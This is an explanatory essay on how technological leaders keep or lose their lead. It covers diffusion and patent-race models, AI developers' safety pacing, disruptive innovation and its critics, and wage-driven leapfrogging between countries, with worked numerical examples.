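Gan's most important assumption is that diffusion is proportional to the gap. If the follower could instead copy at a constant 0.80 units a month until nothing was left to copy, both sides would still gain 1 unit a month before the halt, with the leader 6 units ahead, as in the example. After the halt, the follower would keep its speed and catch up in six months. All the extra time in Gan's result comes from copying slowing down as the gap shrinks.

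Other economists assume something close to the opposite. *R&D Heterogeneity and Countercyclical Productivity Dispersion* (2021), a model of competing firms, sets a maximum gap and moves the follower forward automatically whenever the gap would otherwise exceed it. A follower held at a maximum gap of 6 units would also match the leader's speed. But if the leader halted, the automatic help would end, and the follower would need 30 months to close the gap at 0.20 units a month. Economists use such limits mainly to keep the mathematics manageable, so this is not a reason to expect 30 months. Still, a steady six-month lag is compatible with catch-up times of six, 12 and 30 months, and nobody can tell which is right by measuring the lag more precisely.

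In some growth models, as in Gan's, a follower slows down as it catches up, but the models differ on followers that are far behind. *A Herding-Based Model of Technological Transfer and Economic Convergence* (2026), which deals with Central and Eastern Europe, uses a logistic curve, on which a country's growth slows as it approaches the most advanced country. The curve also caps the follower's growth rate, however much there is to copy, so if the leader grows faster than that cap, the follower keeps falling further behind. This can't happen in Gan's model, because a wider gap always brings more diffusion until the follower grows as fast as the leader.

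Followers also differ in how much they can absorb. In a growth model from *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), a course text, followers catch up at a speed proportional to the gap in logarithms, which amounts to measuring Gan's gap in percentages. The model lets the rate vary between countries because some have institutions that make new knowledge harder to adopt. Gan treats *a* and *d* as independent, but research also prepares a firm to use what it learns from others, which suggests that *a* and *d* move together. If so, anything that weakens a follower's own research would also slow its copying.

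The distinction matters for forecasts such as the one in Tom's Hardware that restrictions on chips and distillation could widen China's lag to nine months. In the worked example, ending the follower's own research would widen the resting gap from 6 units to only 7.5. Widening it to 9 would require cutting *d* by about a third. Chip restrictions could do that only if they also made copying harder, which is plausible because distillation also takes compute.

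## When followers give up and when they jump ahead

In Gan's model the follower keeps working at its usual rate no matter how far behind it is. Real followers have to pay for their research, and may stop funding it if they see little chance of winning. Leaders also react, speeding up when a rival gets close or relaxing when it falls back. Economists study these choices with game theory, looking for a pair of strategies where neither side could do better by changing only its own. Most early models describe a patent race, in which the first firm to make a discovery gets the patent and the other gets nothing.

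### How a tiny head start can end a race

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues describe a race in which a one-day head start drives the other firm out. Two equally capable firms want the same patent. A firm's chance of making the discovery in any given month rises with its experience, meaning the time it has spent on the problem. Neither firm can work faster than the other, so the one that starts later always has less experience. A firm that stops can't come back. The patent is valuable enough to pay for one firm's research, but not for two firms that both carry on until one of them succeeds.

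Suppose the firms start a month apart and both keep going. Research loses money at first, when the chance of success is low, and becomes worthwhile later. Once the leader has enough experience to expect a profit from continuing, even against an active rival, it will certainly stay. The follower, with a month's less experience, still expects a loss, so it quits.

Both firms can foresee this from the beginning. The leader knows it only has to hold out until that date, so it has no reason to leave earlier. The follower knows it would spend money for years and then give up, and its chance of a lucky discovery in the meantime doesn't cover the cost, so it never starts. This is the most extreme form of preemption, because the follower stays out even though its chance of winning might have been almost as good as the leader's. It would compete only if it had some hope of becoming the favorite.

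The result depends on what each firm can credibly threaten. If the follower could commit to doing research no matter what, the leader would expect a loss from staying and would quit instead. Fudenberg and colleagues rule out such commitments because a firm that is losing money can always change its mind. A government that has staked its prestige on a technology may find it harder to back out.

### Research in stages

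Many projects have a research stage followed by a development stage, and a less experienced firm may finish the research stage first by luck. Fudenberg and colleagues show that this possibility can keep a follower in the race.

Suppose the patent is worth 100. A firm's success rate is 0.2 a year in each stage, so a stage takes five years on average. The second stage costs 10 a year, and the interest rate is 5%. A firm in the second stage gains 0.2 × 100 = 20 a year in expectation and pays 10, so it expects to make 10 a year for as long as the race lasts. The value of that position depends on whether a rival is there too:

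alone in stage two: 10/(0.05 + 0.2) = 40

sharing stage two: 10/(0.05 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 22.2

The additional 0.2 in the second line is the rival's success rate, because the rival may end the race at any time.

Now suppose one firm has finished the first stage and the other hasn't. If that stage costs 3 a year, the follower can expect to pay about 15 to finish it, which is less than the 22.2 it would gain by drawing level, so it stays in the race. At 5 a year, it can expect to pay about 25, so it quits at once. The break-even cost is 0.2 × 22.2, or about 4.4 a year.

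While the follower stays in at 3 a year, its position is worth only about 3, but its presence reduces the value of the leader's position from 40 to about 32.

At 5 a year, both firms still work on the first stage, because either may finish it first and then win the rest of the race unopposed. The firms can therefore leapfrog each other before the first discovery, but the race ends in preemption after it.

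If a firm's chance of finishing the first stage grows as it works, an experienced leader that is beaten to the end of that stage may be close enough to finishing it to stay in the race. A follower therefore gains most by leapfrogging early, when the leader would still give up. Depending on the costs, the follower may never start, compete until a certain date and then quit, or stay to the end.

Small changes in the numbers can turn a monopoly back into a race. At a cost of 5 a year, the follower would stay in if the prize were 107 instead of 100.

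### When rivals can't see each other

A follower can also catch up by working harder than the leader realizes. In another model, Fudenberg and colleagues let each firm choose in every round whether to do nothing, advance one step, or advance two steps at more than twice the cost. Each firm knows what its rival did in earlier rounds but not what it is doing now. A follower two or more steps behind gives up, but if it is only one step behind, the outcome is uncertain.

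Suppose that, near the end of such a race, the prize is 100, one step costs 4 and two steps cost 10. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If they finish level, a coin toss decides the winner. If the leader always took one step, the follower would spend 10 for an even chance of winning 100. Always taking two steps would make the follower quit, but then the leader would be paying for a second step it didn't need. So each firm has to be unpredictable. With these numbers, the leader takes two steps 80% of the time, and the follower tries to catch up 12% of the time and otherwise quits.

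The follower draws level in only about 2% of such rounds. But the leader spends 8.8 on average instead of 4, just because it can't see what the follower is doing. The shorter the delay in observing, the closer the follower has to be to the leader before it competes. If the firms could see each other's effort immediately, even the smallest lead would again end the race.

Secrecy also affects when firms reveal their inventions. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models firms that improve an invention in private and choose when to patent it. If they could see each other's progress, they would file earlier, with less valuable inventions, for fear of being beaten. Because progress is secret, they wait longer, and outsiders learn of the inventions later.

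AI developers have models that the public hasn't seen. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study how such hidden models affect two firms that might otherwise restrain themselves. Each firm chooses how fast to develop its technology. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction of the firms' top speed, and if the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. They can avoid that risk by "pacing", or advancing only as fast as safety research does.

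Suppose two firms are level and one secretly goes back to full speed. If *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of full speed, that firm gains 1 − *g* months of full-speed work on its rival each month. If the rival sees new capabilities only after a delay of *L* months, the hidden lead grows to *L*(1 − *g*) before the rival can respond. When safety research moves at half of full speed, a six-month delay allows a lead of three months of full-speed work, and a one-year delay allows six. The rival then starts racing too, but the lead remains.

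If the risk of disaster is low, the firms race however quickly they can observe each other. If it is high enough, pacing can hold however long they take to observe each other, because getting ahead isn't worth the risk. Between these levels, pacing can last only if the delay is below a certain maximum. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators stationed inside AI companies could shorten the delay.

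The hidden lead is permanent in this model only because the firms never learn from each other. If knowledge spread between them at the rate in Gan's model, the extra lead would halve in about five months. A temporary lead might still be worth cheating for, but less so than Fudenberg and Koh's calculation implies.

They also describe a leader that gives up its lead on purpose. A follower has a strong incentive to race until it catches up, after which both firms can pace. If the risk is high enough, the leader does best to slow down and let the follower catch up. But if safety research is too far behind, the leader would have to wait too long, so it would rather keep its lead and accept the danger.

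Slow observation is even more damaging if a firm that stops can't start again. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that firms that observe each other perfectly never go beyond a certain level of technology, because each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop too. If news travels slowly enough, the firm that stops first may fall far behind before its rival responds. Both firms may then race until disaster strikes, even though they would prefer to stop together.

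### Monopolists and newcomers

So far the competitors have differed only in their progress, but a leader that already sells a product also has profits to lose. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist has less reason to innovate because the new product replaces some of the profits it already earns. Economists call this the replacement effect.

Suppose a monopolist earns 60 a year and would earn 100 with a new technology. If a newcomer patented the technology instead, the newcomer would earn 50 and the old monopolist 20. A monopolist that feels safe would gain only 40 a year by innovating, while the newcomer would gain 50. According to *Competition, innovation incentives and the ex ante conservation of capital* (Ruble, 2017), this replacement effect generally makes the incentive to innovate larger under competition. But if patents expire or rivals may imitate, a monopolist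 can value a sufficiently pioneering idea more highly.

A monopolist threatened by a newcomer instead compares its profits with and without the patent, as Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out in 1982. If it would earn 100 a year with the patent and 20 without it, the patent is worth 80 a year to the monopolist and only 50 to the newcomer. The monopolist will outbid the newcomer whenever a monopoly earns more than two competitors earn together, here 100 against 70. This is usually true because competition lowers prices. The monopolist may even buy the technology and never use it.

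Gilbert and Newbery treat research as an auction in which the highest bidder is sure to get the patent. Jennifer Reinganum objected in 1983 that nobody knows when an invention will arrive. Reinganum (1984) explains in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* that this uncertainty can reverse Gilbert and Newbery's result, so that the monopolist invests less than its challenger and wins the patent less than half the time. A monopolist keeps its present profits until somebody succeeds, so working faster ends those profits sooner, while a newcomer has no such profits to lose.

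We can use the same numbers to see when each side is right. Suppose both firms have a success rate of 0.2 a year and the interest rate is 5%. The table shows how much each firm gains by making the discovery today instead of continuing the race. It leaves out the cost of research, which is the same for both.

| If the newcomer wins | Value to the monopolist | Value to the newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| It earns 50 a year and the monopolist 20 | 800 | 556 |
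| It earns 100 a year and the monopolist nothing | 978 | 1,111 |

If the old firm can survive alongside the newcomer, it has more to gain and should try harder, even though the timing is uncertain, because winning lets it prevent competition. But if the new technology would wipe out the old one, the winner will take the whole market and there is no competition to prevent. The only remaining difference between the two firms is the replacement effect, which means that the old firm gains less from winning because it would replace profits it already earns. The newcomer should then try harder.

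Gilbert and Newbery replied that the disagreement came from assumptions about which firm moves first, not from uncertainty. Vickers (1985) reviewed the dispute in *Patent Races and Market Structure* and concluded that no assumption about the order of moves is entirely satisfactory when each firm sets its research effort once, at the start. Real firms revise their budgets during the race.

Another weakness of the auction model is that it ignores patent sales. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, shows that if firms can trade patents, a newcomer that is better at research always wins the race. In the example, the newcomer could sell the patent to the monopolist for between 50 and 80 a year, and both would be better off. The monopolist would keep its market but lose its lead in research.

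Several established firms also find it harder than a monopolist does to keep a newcomer out. Each would benefit if another paid for the patent, so each is tempted to let the others pay. Vickers finds that they can solve this problem with a joint venture, but have reason to form one only if the patent wouldn't cut costs substantially. So in these models, established firms are most vulnerable to large changes in technology. Real firms may not respond to their incentives as the models assume.

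### Whether gaps tend to widen

In 1985, Christopher Harris and John Vickers modeled a race in which two firms take turns paying for steps toward a finish line. As Hopenhayn and Squintani describe it, the follower quits as soon as it falls behind. When Harris and Vickers made the duration of each step uncertain in 1987, the follower no longer quit immediately.

Vickers's thesis contains a similar model, a tug-of-war that a firm wins by getting a certain number of stages ahead. The firms compete hard when they are close. Once one gets ahead, both reduce their efforts considerably, though neither stops, and the leader becomes very likely to win. A model by Gene Grossman and Carl Shapiro, summarized in *Advantage Management Strategy in Competition via Technological Race Perspective*, has much the same results. The leader spends more than the follower, and both spend more if the follower draws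 level. A small lead therefore tends to grow, but a follower can still catch up through luck.

In the model without uncertainty, Vickers finds that a firm's strength depends on how close it is to the finish, how much it values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it does research. A follower with a large advantage in the last three can be the stronger competitor even though it is further from the finish.

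Most technologies involve a series of races, and the winner of one starts the next from a better position. Vickers finds that fierce competition for customers can then make one firm increasingly dominant, while milder competition can lead to frequent changes of leadership.

Suppose a firm with a clear lead earns 50 a year and its follower earns nothing. If two level firms would undercut each other until they earned 10 each, the follower gains 10 by catching up and the leader loses 40 by letting it. The leader has more reason to work hard, so the gap tends to widen. If two level firms would earn 30 each, the follower gains 30 and the leader loses only 20. The follower then has more reason to work hard, so the gap tends to close. Christopher Budd, Harris and Vickers developed this idea in 1993 and found that the gap tends to move toward the position where the two firms' combined profits are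 higher, although other forces can outweigh this. A Gilbert-Newbery monopolist likewise outbids newcomers because it would lose more from their entry than they would gain.

Philippe Aghion and several co-authors built related models of "step-by-step" innovation, in which a follower has to draw level with the leader before it can go ahead. They argue that fierce competition encourages firms that are level to innovate to escape each other, but discourages followers, who would gain little by catching up. In 2005 Aghion and other colleagues tested this on British firms. Innovation was highest at intermediate levels of competition, and followers were further behind leaders, on average, in more competitive industries. Both results fit the theory, but they don't show directly that followers gave up, since a follower can fall behind for many other reasons.

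There is also some evidence that followers take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers in a game lasting at least five rounds. In each round, a player could advance one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. The unsafe choice also had a larger immediate payoff, but it raised the risk of a setback if the player won or tied the race. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead.

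This evidence is weak, despite the paper's title. The planned tests found no support for the idea that a higher maximum risk or a player's attitude to risk would affect the choices. The analysis of players' positions was added afterwards. Among 338 participants, being ahead reduced unsafe choices if both players had just played safe, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Players responded more consistently to their opponent's last move than to their own position, and tended to answer an unsafe move with another. Since nobody could drop out, the experiment can't show whether followers who gamble would have preferred to quit.

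### What decides between dominance and turnover

The most important assumption in the patent-race models is that the prize is too small to cover the costs of two competitors. If it is big enough to cover both, even a large lead won't drive the follower out. Companies and governments that expect enormous rewards from a technology are therefore hard to discourage, whether or not their expectations are reasonable.

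When the prize can cover only one competitor's costs, a lead lasts if the follower has no way to get ahead. The follower can get ahead by reaching the next stage through luck or by making an effort the leader can't see. The leader can reduce the risk of hidden effort by watching its rivals more closely, but it can do little about luck. It has more reason to defend its position when competition for customers is fierce, and less when the new technology would wipe out its existing business.

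The patent-race models also leave out copying, so they overstate the leader's advantage. In the two-stage example, the follower gave up when finishing the first stage would cost about 25, because drawing level was worth only 22.2. Mansfield found that imitating a product cost 65% as much as developing the original, on average. At that rate, the follower would spend only about 16 to finish the stage and would stay in the race.

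## How established firms lose to a new technology

Many firms that lost to a new technology had invested heavily in it, and some had helped to invent it. This conflicts with the patent-race models, which assume that an established firm, or incumbent, can do the new research as well as anyone and only has to decide how much to spend. In the mid-1950s, engineers at the American electronics company RCA built a portable transistor radio, but RCA saw little reason to pursue a product that seemed inferior. Sony entered the American market with small transistor radios, and for years it made them with technology licensed from RCA, as Henderson and Clark recount in *Architectural Innovation* (1990).

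### The S-curve

A graph of a technology's performance over time often looks like a stretched S. Engineers make slow progress at first because they don't know what works. Progress then speeds up, and slows again as the technology nears a limit. A successor with a higher limit often appears when the old technology is near the top of its curve, so the successor performs worse at first.

A common formula for such a curve is

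performance in year *t* = *L* / (1 + exp(−(*t* − *m*)/2))

where *L* is the limit, *m* is the year in which the technology reaches half of it, and exp is the exponential function. Suppose the old technology has a limit of 100 and reached half of it four years before the table starts. The new technology has a limit of 400 and reaches half of it in year 10.

| Year | Old technology | New technology | New as a share of old |
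|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 3 | 3% |
| 2 | 95 | 7 | 8% |
| 4 | 98 | 19 | 19% |
| 6 | 99 | 48 | 48% |
| 8 | 100 | 108 | 108% |
| 10 | 100 | 200 | 200% |

In year 6 the new technology is still less than half as good as the old one, but it matches it in year 7.8. A manager who drew a straight line through the new technology's results for years 4 and 6 would expect it to catch up almost two years later than it does. A firm that needed three years to develop its own version would have to start in year 4.8 to be ready by year 7.8. At that point the new technology was only 28% as good as the old one, and the firm's own sales probably still looked strong.

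Utterback (1993) compares technological competition to the board game Chutes and Ladders. Firms spend most of their time on a gentle slope, where a firm that moves slightly faster than the others eventually gets far ahead. A firm that coasts while technology is changing rapidly can suddenly slide down.

Real technologies are less tidy than the example. Nobody knows a technology's limit in advance, so a slowdown could mean that it is near its limit or that it has had a few bad years. In a 2005 study of 14 technologies in four markets, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis found that performance often jumped after long periods without improvement, and that rival technologies could overtake each other more than once or not at all. Many new technologies that start out inferior stay inferior, and in year 4 of the example a manager couldn't easily tell whether the new technology was one of them. Neural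 networks, now the basis of frontier AI models, spent decades as an inferior technology that might or might not catch up.

### Changes that make skills useless

In 1986 Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson classified major technological changes by their effect on existing skills. A competence-enhancing change builds on what incumbents know. An airline that replaced its propeller planes with jets, for example, could keep its routes and much of its organization. A competence-destroying change requires skills that incumbents don't have. Tushman and Anderson predicted that competence-destroying changes would attract new firms and drive out old ones, while competence-enhancing changes would strengthen the firms already in the lead.

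According to AcaWiki's summary of *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, data on airlines, cement makers and minicomputer makers supported the study's basic predictions. But the airlines never faced a change that destroyed their skills, so the evidence on such changes comes from only two industries. A forecaster using the distinction also has to know beforehand which skills a change will destroy, and makers of photolithography equipment repeatedly got this wrong.

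### Photolithography

Chipmakers use photolithography to print circuits on silicon wafers. A machine called an aligner positions a patterned mask over the wafer and shines light through the mask onto the wafer's light-sensitive coating. The first aligners could print features 15 to 20 microns wide. By the late 1980s, some aligners used the same basic principles to print features less than half a micron wide.

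Henderson and Clark collected data on every product development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. They identified four redesigns that kept the main components but changed how these worked together, a type of change they call architectural innovation. Each redesign brought a new leader. The table shows the leading firm's share of sales in each generation of machine and its share of the next.

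| Generation | Leading firm | Share of this generation | Share of the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact aligner | Cobilt | 44% | under 1% |
| Proximity aligner | Canon | 67% | 21% |
| Scanner | Perkin-Elmer | 78% | 10% |
| First-generation stepper | GCA | 55% | 12% |
| Second-generation stepper | Nikon | 70% | – |

These are shares of cumulative sales up to 1986, when the second-generation stepper was still new, so the figures for that machine are the least reliable.

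Kasper Instruments, which had about half the market for contact aligners in 1973, lost its position to Canon. A contact aligner presses the mask against the wafer, which can damage both. A proximity aligner avoids this by holding the mask slightly above the wafer. In a contact aligner, the mechanism that sets the gap only separates the mask and wafer during alignment, so it hardly affects performance. A proximity aligner needs this mechanism to hold the mask at exactly the right height and exactly parallel to the wafer.

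Kasper treated the proximity aligner as a routine extension of its product line. The company slightly modified its old mechanism, which wasn't accurate enough, and customers rarely used the machine in proximity mode. When customers complained, Kasper blamed errors in processing the wafers, which had been the main problem with its contact aligners. A team at Kasper examined Canon's much better machine and concluded that it was merely a copy of their own. Kasper's sales declined until it left the industry in 1981.

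GCA later made the same mistake about Nikon's stepper. GCA had organized its engineers by component, so few were responsible for understanding how the components affected one another.

Kasper had other troubles, including problems with high-volume manufacturing and several changes of top management. Henderson and Clark also interviewed people who already knew which firms had won, and mistakes are easier to see in hindsight. But the same thing happened to several leaders, most of which had invested heavily in the next generation. In a later study of the industry, summarized in AcaWiki's *Underinvestment and incompetence as responses to radical innovation*, Henderson found that established firms got less from their research on radical changes than newcomers did. The replacement effect could explain why an incumbent spends too little, but not why it gets poor results from what it spends.

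### Disk drives

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, described incumbents that could make the new product but whose best customers didn't want it. His main evidence came from hard disk drives in the 1970s and 1980s. Manufacturers shrank drives from 14 inches to 8, then 5.25 and 3.5, and each new size held less data at first. In 1981 a typical 5.25-inch drive held 10 megabytes and cost $200 per megabyte, while an 8-inch drive held 60 megabytes and cost $50 per megabyte.

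Minicomputer makers bought 8-inch drives and had no use for the smaller 5.25-inch drive. Desktop computer makers found it useful because it took up less space and cost less overall. Its manufacturers kept improving it until it held enough data for minicomputers too.

Seagate, which led the market for 5.25-inch drives, had working prototypes of a 3.5-inch drive in 1985. It shelved them after its main customers showed little interest. Finis Conner, one of Seagate's founders, started a rival company that sold 3.5-inch drives to makers of portable computers.

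Christensen built a general theory of disruptive innovation on such cases in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) and, with Michael Raynor, *The Innovator's Solution* (2003). In this theory, incumbents improve their products faster than customers' needs grow. Newcomers' simpler, cheaper products can then attract the least demanding customers, or people who hadn't bought this kind of product before. Incumbents willingly give up these buyers because they earn little from them. The newcomers improve their products and win more demanding customers, until they take over the main market.

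A newcomer can therefore win before its technology is as good as the old one. If most customers in the S-curve example needed a performance of 60, the new technology would satisfy them in year 6.5, more than a year before it matched the old technology.

### The case against disruption

The historian Jill Lepore attacked the theory in *The New Yorker* in June 2014. She argued that Christensen had picked cases that suited him and stopped following them too soon. Seagate, for instance, was the largest company in the disk-drive industry in 1997, the year *The Innovator's Dilemma* came out. Lepore also pointed out that an investment fund Christensen helped launch in 2000 lost 64% of its value in less than a year, while the Nasdaq stock index lost 50%.

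Christensen replied in an interview with Bloomberg Businessweek that his later books and articles had already dealt with her objections, and accused her of breaking the same rules of scholarship she had accused him of breaking. Christensen et al. (2018) later complained that many people still misunderstood the theory's core concepts. The confusion comes partly from the theory itself. Danneels, in *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered*, had already questioned how to define a disruptive technology and whether the theory could make predictions. If people call a technology disruptive only after it has won, no evidence can count against the theory.

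Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation on 77 cases from his two books (*How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). For each case, they asked one or more experts about four elements of the theory, without mentioning disruption until the end of the conversation.

| Element of the theory | Cases that fit, out of 77 |
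|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The products were outrunning customers' needs | 17 |
| Incumbents were able to respond | 47 |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 48 |

Only seven of the 77 cases, or 9%, had all four elements, even though King and Baatartogtokh resolved disagreements among experts in the theory's favor. If the four elements were unrelated, four or five cases would be expected to have them all by chance.

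The low total is mainly due to the second element, and a defender could object to how the survey measured it. The question was whether products were improving faster than "most customers" could absorb, but a newcomer needs only enough undemanding customers to get started. The other results are harder to dismiss. In more than a third of the cases, incumbents couldn't have responded, because they lacked the skills or the law stopped them, and in more than a third of all cases they didn't flounder.

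King and Baatartogtokh found other reasons for the incumbents' losses. In at least 40% of the cases, changing conditions made large-scale operation more profitable, so only a few firms could survive. In at least 30%, newcomers outnumbered incumbents in a rush to find the best business model. If five incumbents and 95 newcomers each try a different model with equal chances of success, a newcomer will find the best one 95% of the time, even if the incumbents make no mistakes.

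Christensen's forecasts also went wrong. In 1995 he and Joseph Bower warned that disk-drive companies were ignoring 1.8-inch drives just as they had ignored earlier sizes. When a manager at Conner's company disagreed, they told him he was making exactly the mistake they had described. The manager was right. The larger 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch drives continued to dominate, and manufacturers eventually stopped making 1.8-inch ones.

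An expert on disk drives told King and Baatartogtokh that Seagate had overlooked the 3.5-inch drive and temporarily lost its lead, but that Seagate and other companies usually responded well to such threats. Firms can lose a market in the way Christensen described, but he was wrong to present it as the usual way.

### The sailing-ship effect

Forecasts of disruption can also fail because the old technology keeps improving. In 2003 Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would disrupt medical imaging that uses radiation. Instead, better X-ray techniques and then magnetic resonance imaging confined ultrasound to specialized uses such as prenatal care.

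Some writers claim that the threat from a new technology makes the old one improve. They call this the sailing-ship effect, after W. H. Ward's 1967 claim that sailing ships improved more in the 50 years after the steamship appeared than in the previous 300. Gas lighting is another popular example. A few years after Thomas Edison demonstrated his electric lamp in 1879, the Austrian chemist Carl Auer von Welsbach invented a mantle that made gas lamps much brighter.

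Neither example shows that the threat caused the improvement. John Howells in 2002 and Sandro Mendonça in 2013 reexamined the history of sailing ships and found little evidence that competition from steam caused the main advances. Auer arrived at the gas mantle through his research on rare earth elements, not through a gas company's effort to defend its business.

The old technology's average performance can also rise without any improvement in the technology itself. If steamships take over the short coastal routes, the remaining sailing ships will mostly be on long ocean routes where they always did well. Their average speed may go up even if nobody builds a better ship.

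There is better evidence that old technologies can hold out for a long time, whatever the cause. Rahul Kapoor and Ron Adner studied ten photolithography technologies introduced over about 40 years. Kapoor told Knowledge at Wharton that every new technology initially performed better than the existing one, but some never came into general use. One was three or four times as good but lacked something else users needed, as an excellent new camera might lack good enough film. Meanwhile, better components extended the life of older technologies. Industry planners typically expected a new technology to become mainstream within three to five years, but it usually took at least twice as long.

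### Pioneers that lose for other reasons

A pioneer can also lose its market without facing a better technology. Golder and Tellis list several reasons besides cheap imitation. Customers' tastes can change, as when soft-drink buyers moved from lemon to ginger ale and then to cola. A pioneer may design its product before anyone knows what most buyers want, then find it too expensive to change. It may also lack the money or commitment to produce on a large scale.

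In the same study, firms that led during a market's early growth did much better than the pioneers. Only 8% of them failed, and their average market share was 28%, almost three times the pioneers'. Tellis told the Los Angeles Times (1996) that vision, persistence and a willingness to invest mattered more than being first.

This comparison is unfair to the pioneers. They enter the data with their first sale, when nobody knows whether the product will succeed, while early leaders enter only after they have beaten everyone else in a growing market. Some of the difference in failure rates would appear even if early leaders were no better managed than pioneers.

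The results also depend on how broadly one defines a market. Golder and Tellis count Xerox as a latecomer to copying machines because 3M had sold them since 1950. Henderson and Clark call Xerox the pioneer of plain-paper copiers. Narrower definitions would turn some successful followers into pioneers. In a sample of new industrial goods markets, 167 pioneers survived at a significantly higher rate than 267 early followers.

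Pioneers that survive can lose their advantage very slowly. According to *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry*, a study of surviving brands in 34 categories of everyday consumer goods, the second firm to enter needed more than two decades to eliminate the pioneer's advantage in market share. Xerox, by contrast, lost half its share in the almost eight years it took to develop a competitor to the smaller, more reliable copiers of the mid-1970s.

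### Which incumbents survive

Kasper, Perkin-Elmer and GCA all worked on the next generation of machines and still lost, so investment in a new technology is a poor guide to whether an incumbent will survive. A better guide is whether the incumbent already has something scarce that is needed to sell the new technology, such as factories, a sales force or a service network. Economists call these complementary assets.

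*Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets* argues that even when a new technology makes incumbents' skills obsolete, incumbents as a group do better if the technology requires specialized assets, and worse if it requires only generic ones. A small biotechnology company with a promising drug still has to test it on patients and sell it to doctors, so it may need an established drug company as a partner. Amazon could sell books using the internet and ordinary parcel services, which anyone could use. The large bookstore chains' buildings became a burden because the chains had fewer customers to cover the same costs.

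An incumbent also needs the new skills, or a way to get them. Two new types of cancer drug made skills in chemotherapy equally obsolete. Established companies could get all the skills needed for one type, small-molecule targeted drugs, and they didn't fall behind. They did less well with large-molecule drugs, which required a skill they couldn't get. Among makers of industrial robots, too, survival depended on technical ability as well as managers' choices, according to *Disruption lies in the eyes of the beholder*.

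Kapoor's work helps predict how long an incumbent has before a new technology replaces its own. The incumbent has the least time when customers can use the new technology with everything they already own and engineers can do little more to improve the old one. Inkjet printers quickly replaced dot-matrix printers, while high-definition television took decades to become common. These are tendencies, and nobody has turned them into reliable probabilities. Carter (2020) argues in *Putting choice in the spotlight to advance theory on organizational adaptation* that researchers have focused too much on the characteristics of firms and technologies and too little on how managers make choices.

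Sometimes an established firm's best choice is to give up the market. Kodak's rival Fujifilm survived the end of photographic film by using its knowledge of chemicals to make coatings and cosmetics, and by expanding into document processing. It still made a few digital cameras, but they barely covered their operating costs.

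## How nations lose technological leadership

A country can lose its technological lead even if none of its firms makes a mistake. Kasper misunderstood a new kind of machine and Seagate listened to the wrong customers, but all of a country's firms are unlikely to make such mistakes at once. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) proposes that firms in the leading country sensibly turn down a new technology because they would lose money on it at the wages they pay.

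### How experience locks in a leader

The model has two countries, called Britain and America, with equal numbers of workers. Workers either grow food or make manufactured goods. A food worker in either country always produces one unit. Productivity in manufacturing rises with experience, measured by how much the country has manufactured so far. Each additional unit of experience helps less than the one before, so productivity rises quickly at first and then levels off.

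Economists call this learning by doing. In the model, it happens only within a country, so British firms benefit from one another's experience but American firms gain nothing from it. To justify this, Brezis and colleagues quote the economist Alfred Marshall, who wrote in 1890 that in a district devoted to one industry the mysteries of the trade are "as it were in the air". The assumption is extreme, since it rules out all the copying that keeps the follower close in Gan's model.

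Suppose people everywhere spend 60% of their income on manufactured goods and 40% on food. Britain has much more experience, so it makes all the manufactured goods and America grows all the food. British workers then receive 60% of the world's spending and American workers 40%. Because the two workforces are the same size, the British wage is 60/40, or 1.5 times the American wage.

British workers keep learning about manufacturing while Americans learn nothing about it, so the productivity gap widens every year. But the wage ratio stays at 1.5, because it depends only on how people divide their spending. Britain's progress makes manufactured goods cheaper for everyone, so living standards rise at the same rate in both countries. Comparing only incomes would therefore make Britain's lead look constant.

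### A new technology that looks worse

Suppose British productivity with the old technology has leveled off at 10 units per worker. A new technology appears, and a worker with no experience of it can produce 7 units. It will become better than the old one, but only for workers who have used it for a while.

If the American wage is 1 and the British wage is 1.5, the labor cost of one unit is:

British firm, old technology: 1.5/10 = 0.150

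British firm, new technology: 1.5/7 = 0.214

American firm, new technology: 1/7 = 0.143

A British firm that switched to the new technology would raise its costs by 43%. An American firm can undercut the British with it, even though it is less productive at first, because American workers are paid less. Lower wages aren't enough with the old technology, in which Americans have too little experience. American firms will adopt the new technology only if its starting productivity is above 6.67, which is British productivity with the old technology (10) divided by the ratio of British to American wages (1.5). At 6.5, nobody would use it or learn how good it could become.

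Even a farsighted British firm would stay with the old technology. Whatever it learned from the new one would soon help all its British competitors, so it would rather wait to switch until the new technology was cheaper. Since every British firm would reason this way, none would start. Brezis and colleagues suggest that a well-informed government could do better by paying firms to switch early. But the government would have to know which of many inferior technologies had a future.

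American firms begin manufacturing, and their productivity rises as they learn. While both countries manufacture, their manufacturing costs must be equal, so the ratio of British to American wages equals the ratio of British to American productivity. The share of Americans growing food is 0.4 × (wage ratio + 1), which is 97% when the ratio is 10/7. The table holds British productivity constant at 10.

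| American productivity | British wage relative to American | American workers in manufacturing | British workers in manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.43 | 3% | 100% |
| 8 | 1.25 | 10% | 100% |
| 9 | 1.11 | 16% | 100% |
| Just under 10 | 1.00 | 20% | 100% |
| Just over 10 | 1.00 | 100% | 20% |
| 12 | 0.83 | 100% | 12% |
| 15 | 0.67 | 100% | 0% |

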